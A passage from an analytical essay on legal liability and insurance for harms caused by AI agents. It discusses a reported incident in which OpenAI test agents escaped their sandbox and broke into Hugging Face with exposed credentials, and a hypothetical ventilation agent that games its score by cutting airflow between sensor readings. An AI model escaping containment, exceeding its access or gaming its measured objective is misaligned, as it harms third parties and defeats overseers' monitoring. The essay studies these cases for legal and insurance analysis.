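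The count of more than 80 incidents makes a future case harder to class. A company that has lost control that often, and changes nothing, can be almost sure of losing control again. The likely victims would also have to be a small group, and agents on the internet could attack almost anyone. But OpenAI's report describes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, in unrelated training work. If staff had known about this at the time, Hugging Face could argue that it belonged to a small group of likely victims.

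The agents' reasoning, like an unread prediction in the ventilation agent's log, shows at most what OpenAI might have learned by reading it sooner. It doesn't show that OpenAI intended the intrusion, whereas a human contractor who wrote that an intrusion was "arguably unauthorized" and then went ahead would have a hard time denying their own intent.

Criminal law has the same difficulty. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, requires intent, and according to a law firm's note on Mondaq, no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the same actions would probably have broken that statute if a person had carried them out. It also sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which predates autonomous agents, over whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be a crime.

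### Foreseeability in negligence

A negligence claim by Hugging Face would be much stronger on this point. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents, meant to be isolated from one another, would organise themselves and attack a third party to investigate a scoring check that did not exist. Hugging Face would reply that OpenAI ran agents with advanced hacking skills in an environment they had already escaped from, and that the agents hacked someone.

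The second description suits this purpose better because it identifies a precaution. Engineers build sandboxes for hacking tests because the models might otherwise hack something outside them. Judge Posner's example of an escaped tiger is an almost exact parallel.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it did not breach its duty of care. It found a flaw on 5 July, fixed it, and restarted the tests only after adding other restrictions. The agents then got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw. A court might accept that no reasonable company could have found that flaw in two days. But fixing the first flaw closed only one route, like an alarm that detects only one of the ventilation agent's tricks. The warning signs showed that the agents kept looking for ways out, so a careful company might have cut the test environment off from the internet altogether or had someone watch the agents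 more closely.

OpenAI's report supports the argument for closer monitoring. It concludes that the guardrails the company uses in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, and a precaution that a company already has is usually inexpensive to use. OpenAI had left the guardrails off because safeguards that block an agent's actions would distort the results. A monitor that only alerted staff would not necessarily have affected the score, at least until someone intervened.

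OpenAI could not rely much on the agents' independence. It has called the incident a "warning shot" that showed AI agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed". In a California damages suit, a defence based on that phrase would come very close to arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, a defence that the state's AB 316 forbids. A Lawfare article criticised OpenAI's first disclosure on similar grounds, because the disclosure presented the failure as neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox.

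Hugging Face might still lose a negligence claim because American courts often refuse damages to a claimant whose only loss is financial, however foreseeable that loss was. This rule could prevent it from recovering engineers' overtime and forensic fees.

### A general liability policy

A standard general liability policy would probably not cover the break-in, whether or not it counted as an accident. The policy defines property damage as physical injury to tangible property or loss of its use, and since 2001 the standard form has excluded electronic data from tangible property. Copying datasets and stealing credentials therefore do not count as property damage, and many policies also exclude claims over the disclosure of confidential data.

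Hugging Face's best argument would be that it lost the use of its machines while it rebuilt them, since a computer is tangible property even if its files are not. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2010), a federal appeals court required an insurer to defend an advertising company after a man alleged that its software had made his computer unusable. The argument would be weaker if Hugging Face's machines were virtual servers rented from a cloud provider, because the physical computers would have kept running.

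Coverage for California's suit faces a separate obstacle, because a general liability policy pays damages and the state is mostly asking for other remedies. In *Bank of the West v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that such a policy did not cover a claim under the same unfair competition statute, which allows courts to order restitution but not damages. Civil penalties are no easier to insure. OpenAI has a slightly stronger argument for coverage of the nuisance claim, depending on what a judge orders it to pay for.

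If the agents had instead shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the policy's injury requirement would be met, and the insurer would then ask whether the injury was an accident. In a state like Hawaii, OpenAI should be covered, because its staff knew at most that agents might escape.

California's two-step test would be harder for OpenAI to pass. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards, and on 27 June its staff decided not to stop the run. Both were choices, even if poor ones. At the second step, OpenAI could argue that the unknown software flaw and the agents' escape were unexpected events between its decision to run the test and the injury. On the narrower reading of the case law, illustrated by the speeding driver who hits another car, this would be an accident. On Judge Rennie's reading in the Meta case, the insurer would probably win if the complaint were worded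 like California's.

OpenAI's response once it saw the full record supports the narrower reading. The company stopped the evaluation, quarantined the research model and, on 25 July, ended all training and use of it. Meta allegedly wanted the engagement that its recommender produced, whereas OpenAI clearly did not want the break-in. But OpenAI's position is weaker because its staff had seen parts of the record in May and June, when the reaction was much milder.

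### A cyber policy

Cyber insurance fits the loss better because it covers costs such as forensic work, restoring systems and claims over stolen data. The coverage questions differ between the victim's policy and the developer's.

For Hugging Face, the natural trigger for cover is unauthorised access to its systems, and the access was unauthorised from its side whatever anyone at OpenAI intended. As with the schoolmaster killed by his pupils, taking the victim's point of view avoids the difficulty about intent. Wording that requires a malicious or criminal attacker would bring that difficulty back, because these agents were seeking information about a test and no one has found that they acted with malice. Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing whether a rogue agent fits the description of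 a cyber criminal.

Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* argues that standard cyber liability wording assumes a negligent act or failure by an identifiable person or company, which is missing when an agent acts by itself. That seems overstated in OpenAI's case. People at OpenAI chose the safeguards, saw the alerts and restarted the tests, so a claimant could allege many human failures. The argument is stronger for a company that took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of an agent.

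### Proving too much

In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while training and testing its models, that it knew the models were dangerous, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. If the state proves all this, it will have a strong case against OpenAI. Any insurer will also have a strong case for not paying, because the first allegation describes deliberate conduct and the other two leave little room for an unforeseen event.

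In a similar California case, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), the Court of Appeal upheld a public nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2022, the same court held that ConAgra's insurers did not have to pay its share of the clean-up, because the knowledge that made the company liable also made its conduct wilful and therefore uninsurable. OpenAI's position is better than ConAgra's, because it knew that a test might go wrong, whereas the paint companies knew that ordinary use of their product would poison children.

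California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The word "missed" might help OpenAI, because missing a sign is an oversight, which can be an accident even under the two-step test. A policyholder's lawyer would emphasize that word because an insurer's duty to defend is so broad in California.

OpenAI has a similar problem with its own evidence. It has to defend its testing methods by explaining that it switched off the safeguards deliberately and for good reasons, which helps an insurer at the first step. To show that the attack was unexpected, it has to stress that the people in charge did not know what another team had seen in May, and this helps a claimant prove negligence.

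California loses little by alleging deliberate wrongdoing, because it mainly wants penalties and a court order, and OpenAI can pay without insurance. A business that needs compensation, particularly from a smaller developer, would do better to allege that the company overlooked the warnings, since insurance is more likely to cover that. But California's complaint is public, and the insurer could cite it to dispute coverage.

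## What do AI exclusions and AI-specific policies change?

The disputes over what counts as an accident concern policies that do not mention AI. An insurer can avoid them by adding a sentence about AI to the policy, and American insurers have had a standard one available since January 2026.

### Silent AI cover and why insurers are ending it

Most business policies still neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. If an AI system injures someone, the policy applies as it would to any other injury. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?* *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a July 2026 estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in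 silent cover that nobody had priced. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer that sells explicit AI cover and so has an interest in the number being high.

Insurers dislike silent cover because it exposes them to a risk they never charged for. They also don't know what to charge. An insurer can use decades of fire records to price warehouse cover, but AI has little loss history, and the losses so far have almost nothing in common. CSIS's examples range from the 812 Canadian dollars at stake in the Air Canada chatbot case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so their average would be of little use to an underwriter.

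In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged that generative AI fails three of the nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable. One of the three concerns information, because a policyholder usually knows far more than its insurer about how it uses AI. Learned objectives make this worse because the policyholder may not know what objective its system has learned. The ventilation developer could have answered every question on an insurer's form honestly, and the insurer would still not have learned that the fans stopped between readings.

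Another failed test concerns the largest possible loss, because one faulty model can cause thousands of claims at once. If an insurer covered 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of a $2 million claim each year, it would expect two claims a year, and the chance of nine or more would be less than 1 in 4,000. With $16 million, enough for eight claims, the insurer could almost certainly pay everyone.

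Now suppose that all 1,000 companies run the same agent. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that an update gives the agent a dangerous habit, and the habit leads to a claim at one company in five. Each company's risk is still

1/100 × 1/5 = 1/500,

and the average cost is still $4 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it pays 200 claims, or $400 million. That is a century of premiums. Signing up more customers normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but here it only makes the bad year worse.

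Older technology can fail in this way too, as a faulty batch of tyres does. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before anyone notices. AI differs mostly in reach. A flaw in a widely used model can spread beyond one factory's products to every business that runs the model, in every country at once, as the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re points out in PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*.

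### The standard generative-AI exclusions

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the industry's standard forms and belongs to the data company Verisk, introduced three optional exclusions, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2025). The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so it would not affect the poisoned worker's claim. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy that covers injuries from products and completed work.

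If the CG 40 47 exclusion applies to an injury, the insurer pays nothing, whether or not the injury was an accident, so it no longer matters what the developer expected or whether its design choices were deliberate. If the exclusion does not apply, those questions still matter, because the policy covers only an "occurrence". A developer with this exclusion in its policy therefore has to win two arguments instead of one, though the insurer generally bears the burden of proving that the exclusion applies.

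The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". They give five examples of such output (code, text, video, audio and images) but do not limit the definition to them. In Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk said it had drawn on definitions from government sources and from the association of state insurance regulators.

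The ventilation agent meets the first half of the definition because it is a learning system trained on the sensor readings and scores from its own trial runs. Whether it meets the second half is more doubtful. The agent reads its sensors and sets the fans every ten minutes, and in ordinary English a fan setting is a response to a reading. The insurer would add that the definition's list of examples is expressly open-ended.

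The developer has the better argument, though. All five examples are things that a person could read, watch, hear or run on a computer, and a fan setting is none of these. If any output counted as a response, so would a spam filter's label on an email, and the word "generative" would not limit the exclusion at all. Courts also tend to read exclusions narrowly and interpret unclear wording against the insurer. The original ventilation agent therefore probably falls outside CG 40 47.

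The result changes if the developer built the agent on a large language model that writes out its plans and sends commands to the fans as code. That agent is generative AI on any reading. It could learn the same behavior and poison the same worker, but her claim would be uninsured. The distinction makes some sense for an underwriter worried about one language model failing in thousands of businesses, but none for the worker, whose injury is the same either way.

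### How far does "arising out of" reach?

American courts usually read "arising out of" broadly. In *Acceptance Insurance Co. v. Syufy Enterprises* (1999), a faulty roof hatch injured a contractor's employee who was working on a theatre building. The California Court of Appeal held that the injury arose out of the contractor's work because the phrase requires only a minimal causal connection, even though the work was unrelated to the fault in the hatch. The phrase appeared there in a clause that granted cover. Some courts read it more narrowly in exclusions, but many do not.

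On the broad reading, an insurer could use CG 40 47 to deny a claim even if the machine that hurt someone was not generative. Suppose an engineer had asked a chatbot to draft the ventilation agent's scoring rule, and the draft contained the flaw. The chatbot created content, even though the fan controller does not, and the injury has at least a minimal connection to that content. Few software companies could now show that they wrote all their code without a chatbot. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, warns that a business that uses generative AI in any part of its work may have gaps in its cover that its broker has not noticed.

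A sensible court would require more than this, perhaps that the generative system's output substantially caused the injury. Otherwise a builder could lose cover for a collapsed wall because a chatbot had helped write the price quote. But no court seems to have interpreted the forms yet, so a developer that buys a policy today can't know which reading a court would adopt.

The forms also affect policies that do not contain them. PropertyCasualty360 says the exclusions clarify that general liability policies were never meant to cover generative AI, but also says that adding one will generally reduce cover. These statements are hard to reconcile, since an exclusion can reduce cover only if the policy would otherwise have provided it. A developer whose policy does not mention AI could cite the second statement to argue that it is covered, and could add that its insurer chose not to use a ready-made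 exclusion.

### "Absolute" exclusions

Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. CSIS describes proposed wording from W.R. Berkley that would remove cover for any claim concerning the "actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products and services that have AI built into them. The brokerage Founder Shield told AFP that some standard policies now contain an "absolute AI exclusion" of this kind (The Star, *Who covers AI business blunders?*).

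Berkley's definition of AI resembles the one the OECD agreed in 2023. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate output, and Reuters (2025) points out that even a statistical model might qualify. The ventilation agent certainly would, and so might a formula that a lift company uses to decide which lifts to inspect first. If the company's general liability policy contained Berkley's exclusion and a lift fell because the formula had left it uninspected, the insurer could refuse to pay for the injury, even though it looks like any other lift accident.

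The word "alleged" matters because the duty to defend depends heavily on the complaint. If a claimant asserts that AI was involved, the defendant could lose its cover even if she is wrong. The poisoned worker's lawyer, who wants an insured defendant, would therefore describe a ventilation controller with no minimum airflow and leave out the term "AI". That probably wouldn't work for long, because the wording also applies to actual use of AI, and the developer's own advertising presumably mentions AI.

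### Who has asked for exclusions?

State regulators review the policy forms of licensed insurers, so requests for exclusions leave a record. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Insurers seeking these exclusions include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine and W.R. Berkley. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests.

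That figure is a share of requests, not of policies. An insurer with an approved exclusion may not use it, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. However, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in August, with no product from a state-licensed insurer to replace the lost cover. The United States has millions of business policies, so exclusions remain the exception. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), expects the growth in filings to lead to wider adoption soon.

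Injuries may also be more likely to be covered than other losses. The Geneva Association's October 2025 report compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and found that 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. Bodily injury and physical damage from AI defects were among the few that remained insurable, under general and product liability policies. But the report came out before the January forms took effect, and CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 remove this cover from any policy an insurer adds them to.

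The standard exclusions will probably widen. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own over several steps. Depending on how they define agentic AI, these exclusions could apply to the ventilation agent, while the generative-AI exclusions probably don't. Brokers have begun to object. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

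### Cyber cover when nobody has hacked anything

Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies instead of excluding AI. QBE, for instance, told Claims Journal that its cyber policies still cover the loss if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Other incidents are more difficult because most cyber policies assume a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data, and an AI agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it.

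Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. There is no hacker, and the agent's initial access may have been authorised. This is a harder case than the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim never gave the agents permission.

The company could argue by analogy with a dishonest employee. Insurers treat an employee's theft as unauthorised even if he used a valid login, because the company gave him access for a different purpose. Similarly, an agent with permission to repair flaws has no permission to exploit them. Whether this argument works may depend on how the policy defines individual words. CSIS reports that a review of the Hugging Face break-in, with input from about 700 security chiefs, advised companies to check how their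 policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does. According to The Star, one commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as though it were a regular employee and ended up with a special policy.

Some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. That wording works only if an agent must either follow its design or malfunction, and the ventilation agent did neither. Insurers have a fair reason to exclude bad business decisions made by working software, because a company that lets an agent buy stock should bear the cost of overstocking. But the exclusion should then refer to what the company authorised, because "as designed" leaves room for the same argument that courts already have about accidents.

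Even a broad cyber policy is unlikely to cover the poisoned worker's claim, because cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury. If an AI exclusion in the developer's general liability policy also applies to her claim, the developer needs a policy written for AI to cover it.

### Policies written for AI

Several insurers now sell AI-specific policies that replace the accident test with different triggers. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if the system performs worse than a level the insurer and customer have agreed on, such as a maximum error rate. Armilla, a specialist firm backed by Lloyd's of London syndicates, covers underperformance, invented output and breaches of regulations. It tests a model before insuring it and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI.

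A performance trigger avoids most of the problems with "accident", because nobody has to ask what the developer intended or expected, or what a reasonable engineer would have foreseen. The policy can pay even if the developer was certain that its system would make mistakes. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance, told AFP that no technical method can fully prevent errors, because AI systems are statistical models. Suppose a document reader normally misreads 2% of forms and the policy pays if the rate goes above 3%. The customer bears the cost of the expected errors, and the insurance covers only the uncertain part. The accident test is based on the same requirement of chance, but it depends on state of mind instead of a measured error rate.

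The trigger has a serious weakness for learned objectives, though. The natural measure of the ventilation agent's performance is the share of sensor readings within the safe range, and the agent scored 100% on it while also meeting its energy target. A policy based on those figures would not have paid on the day the worker was poisoned, because the agent had learned to satisfy the measure that the policy used. Any system that learns to score well in training without doing the intended task can cause harm that a policy based on the same score won't pay for.

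The remedy is to measure something that the training never rewarded. For example, the policy could use a separate air monitor that records every minute. If the air became unsafe for three minutes in each ten-minute cycle, the monitor would show safe air only 70% of the time, far below any level that an insurer would accept. An insurer that required such a monitor would probably also have discovered the pattern before anyone was hurt.

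A similar gap may exist in policies for robots. According to PYMNTS, Axis Insurance covers bodily injury and property damage from failures of an AI system's navigation or perception. This coverage fits a warehouse robot that doesn't see a worker better than a robot that sees and steers correctly but pursues the wrong goal, like the agent that followed the wrong bot past the coloured spheres. The owner of the second robot would have to persuade Axis that pursuing a wrong goal counts as a failure of navigation.

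Another risk of buying an AI policy to replace excluded cover is that the two policies may define AI differently. The general liability insurer could say that the ventilation agent produces "responses" and is therefore generative AI, while the AI insurer could say that it only moves fans and is therefore not generative AI. The developer could lose both disputes and have no cover. It can protect itself by ensuring that the definition in the new policy matches the exclusion in the old one word for word.

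Coverage limits are also low. Armilla insures a company for up to $25 million and AIUC for up to $50 million. If every copy of the ventilation agent had the dangerous behavior and together they injured fifty people in a year, at $2 million each, claims would total $100 million. A $25 million policy would cover only twelve of those injuries in full.

### Will the market fill the gap?

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries are exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several existing kinds of policy already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and that policies that expressly cover it will grow as cyber insurance did. They put the American cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Munich Re's estimate of nearly $15 billion for the whole world, but the market is large on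 either figure. They also want courts and scholars to treat AI losses in separate categories, so that a problem with insuring one kind doesn't determine the rules for the others.

A market for AI insurance can still grow as exclusions spread. In cyber insurance, insurers first removed the risk from standard policies and then sold cover for it separately. Demand for AI cover also seems strong. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Von Gablenz, who has a commercial interest in AI insurance, thinks its market could outgrow the cyber market. The consultancy Deloitte is more cautious and forecasts up to $4.8 billion in premiums by 2032.

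Their argument is weaker on timing, because the new exclusions remove silent cover, which is the part that exists today. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly twenty years to mature. If AI-specific insurance takes that long, it will come too late for a worker whom an agent poisons in 2028. General liability policies reduce this problem a little. They usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year even if the lawsuit comes later, so an exclusion added in 2027 leaves a 2026 injury covered. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also warns that strict liability could make insurance against injuries so expensive that it harms the people it is meant to protect.

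The comparison with cyber insurance is least convincing for the largest losses. In the public prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its share sale, Anthropic warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

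Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later sue them for leaving one out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that the company also listed its chief executive's reputation as a risk. Past events are better evidence than these lists. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. OpenAI had reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks by October 2025, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that accounts of the amount differ. Both companies were then considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

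Abraham and Sharkey advise separating the categories, and once that is done, they and Anthropic could both be right. A single worker's poisoning is an ordinary injury claim of a kind insurers have priced for a century, and the market will probably cover it again once insurers have some experience of AI. A catastrophe whose losses exceed the whole industry's capital is uninsurable whatever its cause. The harder category lies between these two. Fifty injuries from one learned habit would cost $100 million, which is more than the specialist policies pay but little enough for the general insurance industry to absorb. Insurers will offer that much cover only if they can tell how many of their customers depend on the same model, and at present they mostly can't.

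## Which rules compensate victims without asking whether it was an accident?

The poisoned worker can win her case and still collect nothing if the developer's policy excludes AI or if its insurer shows that the poisoning was not an accident. Legislatures can write rules that make it matter less to her whether it was an accident. Some of these rules only make it easier to hold the developer liable, so the insurer can still dispute whether the harm was an accident when the developer files a claim. Others also specify where the money comes from.

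### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts hold firms strictly liable for harm caused by blasting rock because they treat blasting as abnormally dangerous. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. The claimant must prove that this danger caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless or that a product was defective.

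Some proposals would put advanced AI in this category by statute. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would do so for systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, and each company responsible for such a system would be liable for the whole loss. Weaker systems would stay under ordinary negligence law. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) doesn't use the category's name, but it would similarly make developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Deployers and end users would be exempt. Neither proposal would help the worker, because a fan controller is a narrow system and one poisoning is not a catastrophe.

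Without a statute, a court would have to apply the Restatement's test, which requires a foreseeable risk. Alexander and colleagues contrast AI with dynamite, which is highly dangerous but does its damage within predictable limits. They also warn that a design defect in an AI system may be impossible to identify, which is a problem for product liability claims. A claimant injured by an abnormally dangerous activity, however, need not prove a defect.

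The trade group TechNet objects that strict liability is meant for inherently dangerous activities, not for technologies used in nearly every sector (Gilrein, 2026, *HB 8052*). This objection is strong for deploying AI, because common use defeats a strict liability claim. It is weaker for training and testing the largest models, which only a few companies do. Those activities seldom hurt outsiders directly, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

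The requirement that the risk remain despite reasonable care is a bigger obstacle. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Posner refused to impose strict liability because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. The worker would lose for the same reason, because a minimum airflow would remove nine-tenths of the risk in her building and the remaining risk is not highly significant. The doctrine fits better where a developer has taken every known precaution and still can't predict what its agent will do.

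A claimant who succeeded might also help the developer's insurer, because she would have proved that the developer deliberately carried on an activity with a foreseeable and highly significant risk. Under California's two-step test, the insurer could then argue that the conduct was deliberate and the harm was not unforeseen.

### Rhode Island's comparison with a human

The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 5224* (2025), introduced in January, comes closer to covering harms from learned objectives. It would make a developer strictly liable if its model injured someone through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The claimant would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer's own intentions and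 foresight would not matter.

State Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI", according to What'sUpNewp (2025). She meant harm that the user never intended. The bill would therefore treat some conduct as accidental even though it would be a deliberate crime if a person did it.

Under the bill, if a person who acted as the system did would have had a particular state of mind, the jury presumes that the system had it too, unless the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer may not argue that AI systems are incapable of mental states. The presumption supplies the wrong by the machine that vicarious liability for AI otherwise lacks. But matching AI actions to human ones may hide important differences between the two, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties*.

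A developer would have two defences:

- The system met the standard of care for humans who do the same job.
- The injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the system performed worse than the user intended but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human.

The ventilation agent seems to fail both. A caretaker who switched off the fans for six minutes in every ten, with people in a sealed room, would be negligent. The developer might reply that the agent should be compared with a caretaker who had only its sensor readings. The bill does not specify how much the imaginary human knows, which could decide many cases.

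But the 2025 bill would not apply to the original agent. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million, and modified copies of them. If the ventilation company had built its agent on such a model, the worker could sue the model's developer. She would have to show that the ventilation company could not reasonably have anticipated the fans-off habit, although its engineers had seen similar tricks. A narrow description of the risk would therefore help her here, whereas a broad one would help her in a negligence claim. If she failed, she could still sue the ventilation company in negligence.

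The Senate's version stalled on 18 March 2025, when a committee recommended holding it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*. Representatives tried again with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which has no computing threshold and also protects users. The worker would probably win under this version, unless the property company had been negligent. But *H 8052* makes the two defences "absolute", and they would also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. In that respect the bill would protect developers more than the law it would replace, because the developer of a driving system that drove as well as a careful human could escape even a claim that a cheap safeguard would have prevented the crash.

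In his letter for TechNet, Gilrein objects that the presumption treats statistical systems as if they had minds. That objection matters less for negligence, which depends on conduct, than for intentional torts. His stronger arguments are that nobody knows what the human standard of care is for a general-purpose model, and that developers would find the exposure hard to insure. On 26 March 2026, a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052*.

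### The UK's automated-vehicle law

The UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the motor insurer liable in the first instance for death, injury or property damage if an insured vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself. The victim must prove the accident, her loss and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. If she was partly to blame, a court reduces her damages. This rule has been in force since 21 April 2021, according to the current text of UK Parliament's *Automated vehicles*.

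The insurer can then claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as the carmaker. It has to prove negligence or a defect, so the two companies still argue about foreseeability and alternative designs, but by then the victim has a right to payment. If the insurer cannot prove either, motorists bear the cost through their premiums.

The victim still has to show that there was an "accident", which the Act does not define. Suppose a car has learned to get past queues by mounting the pavement, and it hits a pedestrian there. An insurer might argue that this was not an accident, because the car's sensors and steering worked perfectly and the manoeuvre was purposeful, in that it advanced the car's objective.

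That argument would probably fail. The pedestrian neither expected nor designed the collision, and the House of Lords took the victim's point of view when it called the schoolmaster's killing an accident. English judges have also read "accident" broadly in other road traffic laws. In *Chief Constable of Staffordshire v Lees* (1981), a driver deliberately drove through a locked gate, and the court held that this was an accident under the breath-test law. A narrow reading would also undermine the 2018 Act, since self-driving software chooses nearly every manoeuvre it makes. When courts reduce damages for a victim's own carelessness, the Act requires them to treat the vehicle's "behaviour" as the insurer's fault, and that word covers choices as well as breakdowns.

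Insurers can't avoid this liability by writing their own definition of "accident" into a policy, because the Act bars terms that limit it. The main exception is for owners who alter the software or skip safety-critical updates. An AI exclusion like those American insurers have adopted would therefore not affect the pedestrian's claim.

Nothing similar exists for buildings. If it did, the property company would have to insure each building that the ventilation agent controls. The insurer would pay the worker and then seek to recover the money from the developer. On the earlier figures, the cover would cost about $4,000 per building per year before expenses, or $400 with the minimum airflow.

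### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand has gone further and separated compensation from liability altogether. Its round-the-clock no-fault scheme began in April 1974, according to a guide for employers by Business Central (2025). A public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings. Employers, workers and vehicle owners fund the scheme through levies, and taxes fund cover for people without jobs.

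New Zealand's *Accident Compensation Act 2001* uses the word "accident" but defines it as a list of physical events, including the application of an external force to the body, a burn, and the inhalation of a gas "on a specific occasion". The general definition does not depend on whether anyone intended, expected or could have foreseen the injury. The poisoned worker inhaled bad air on a specific afternoon, so she suffered an accident under the Act and does not have to prove anything about the agent or its training.

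Her case is harder if the air made her ill over a winter, because the definition excludes gradual processes. A separate provision covers gradual harm from work, including harm from an environment with "a particular property or characteristic". Even then, the Corporation may refuse cover if people employed in "that type of environment" are not at significantly greater risk than others. The outcome again depends on how someone describes the risk, since offices in general are safe but those whose fans stop for six minutes in every ten are not. A visitor who fell ill gradually would usually have no cover.

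Intent also matters in a few cases. The scheme treats inhaling a virus as an accident only if it results from "the criminal act of a person" other than the victim. If an AI agent released a virus and no human had committed a crime, the people who inhaled it would not be covered. The scheme generally covers mental injury without physical injury only after certain crimes by another person or a sudden event at work, so someone who develops delusions after months of talking to a chatbot would probably get nothing.

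In exchange for this cover, New Zealanders gave up the right to sue for compensatory damages for injuries the scheme covers. This bar can matter even when the wrong was deliberate. In *2023 NZSC 49*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand had to decide how the scheme affected a claim by a woman whom an air force colleague had sexually assaulted and falsely imprisoned. The ventilation developer would owe the worker nothing for her lost wages and pain, although a court could still award punitive damages for outrageous conduct. An overseas developer with no staff in the country might also pay nothing towards the scheme.

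### The nuclear model

Nuclear liability law was written for losses too large for any one company to cover. Under the treaties that many countries follow, the plant's operator is liable without proof of fault, and claimants cannot sue its suppliers. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must carry insurance or similar security. Its liability is usually capped, and governments cover some of the losses above the cap. The operator is normally liable even for sabotage, so victims can still be compensated when an outsider causes the harm deliberately.

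The American system spreads the largest losses across the industry. Each large plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If a disaster costs more, the owner of every reactor has to pay up to about $166 million. With 95 reactors, that makes

$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

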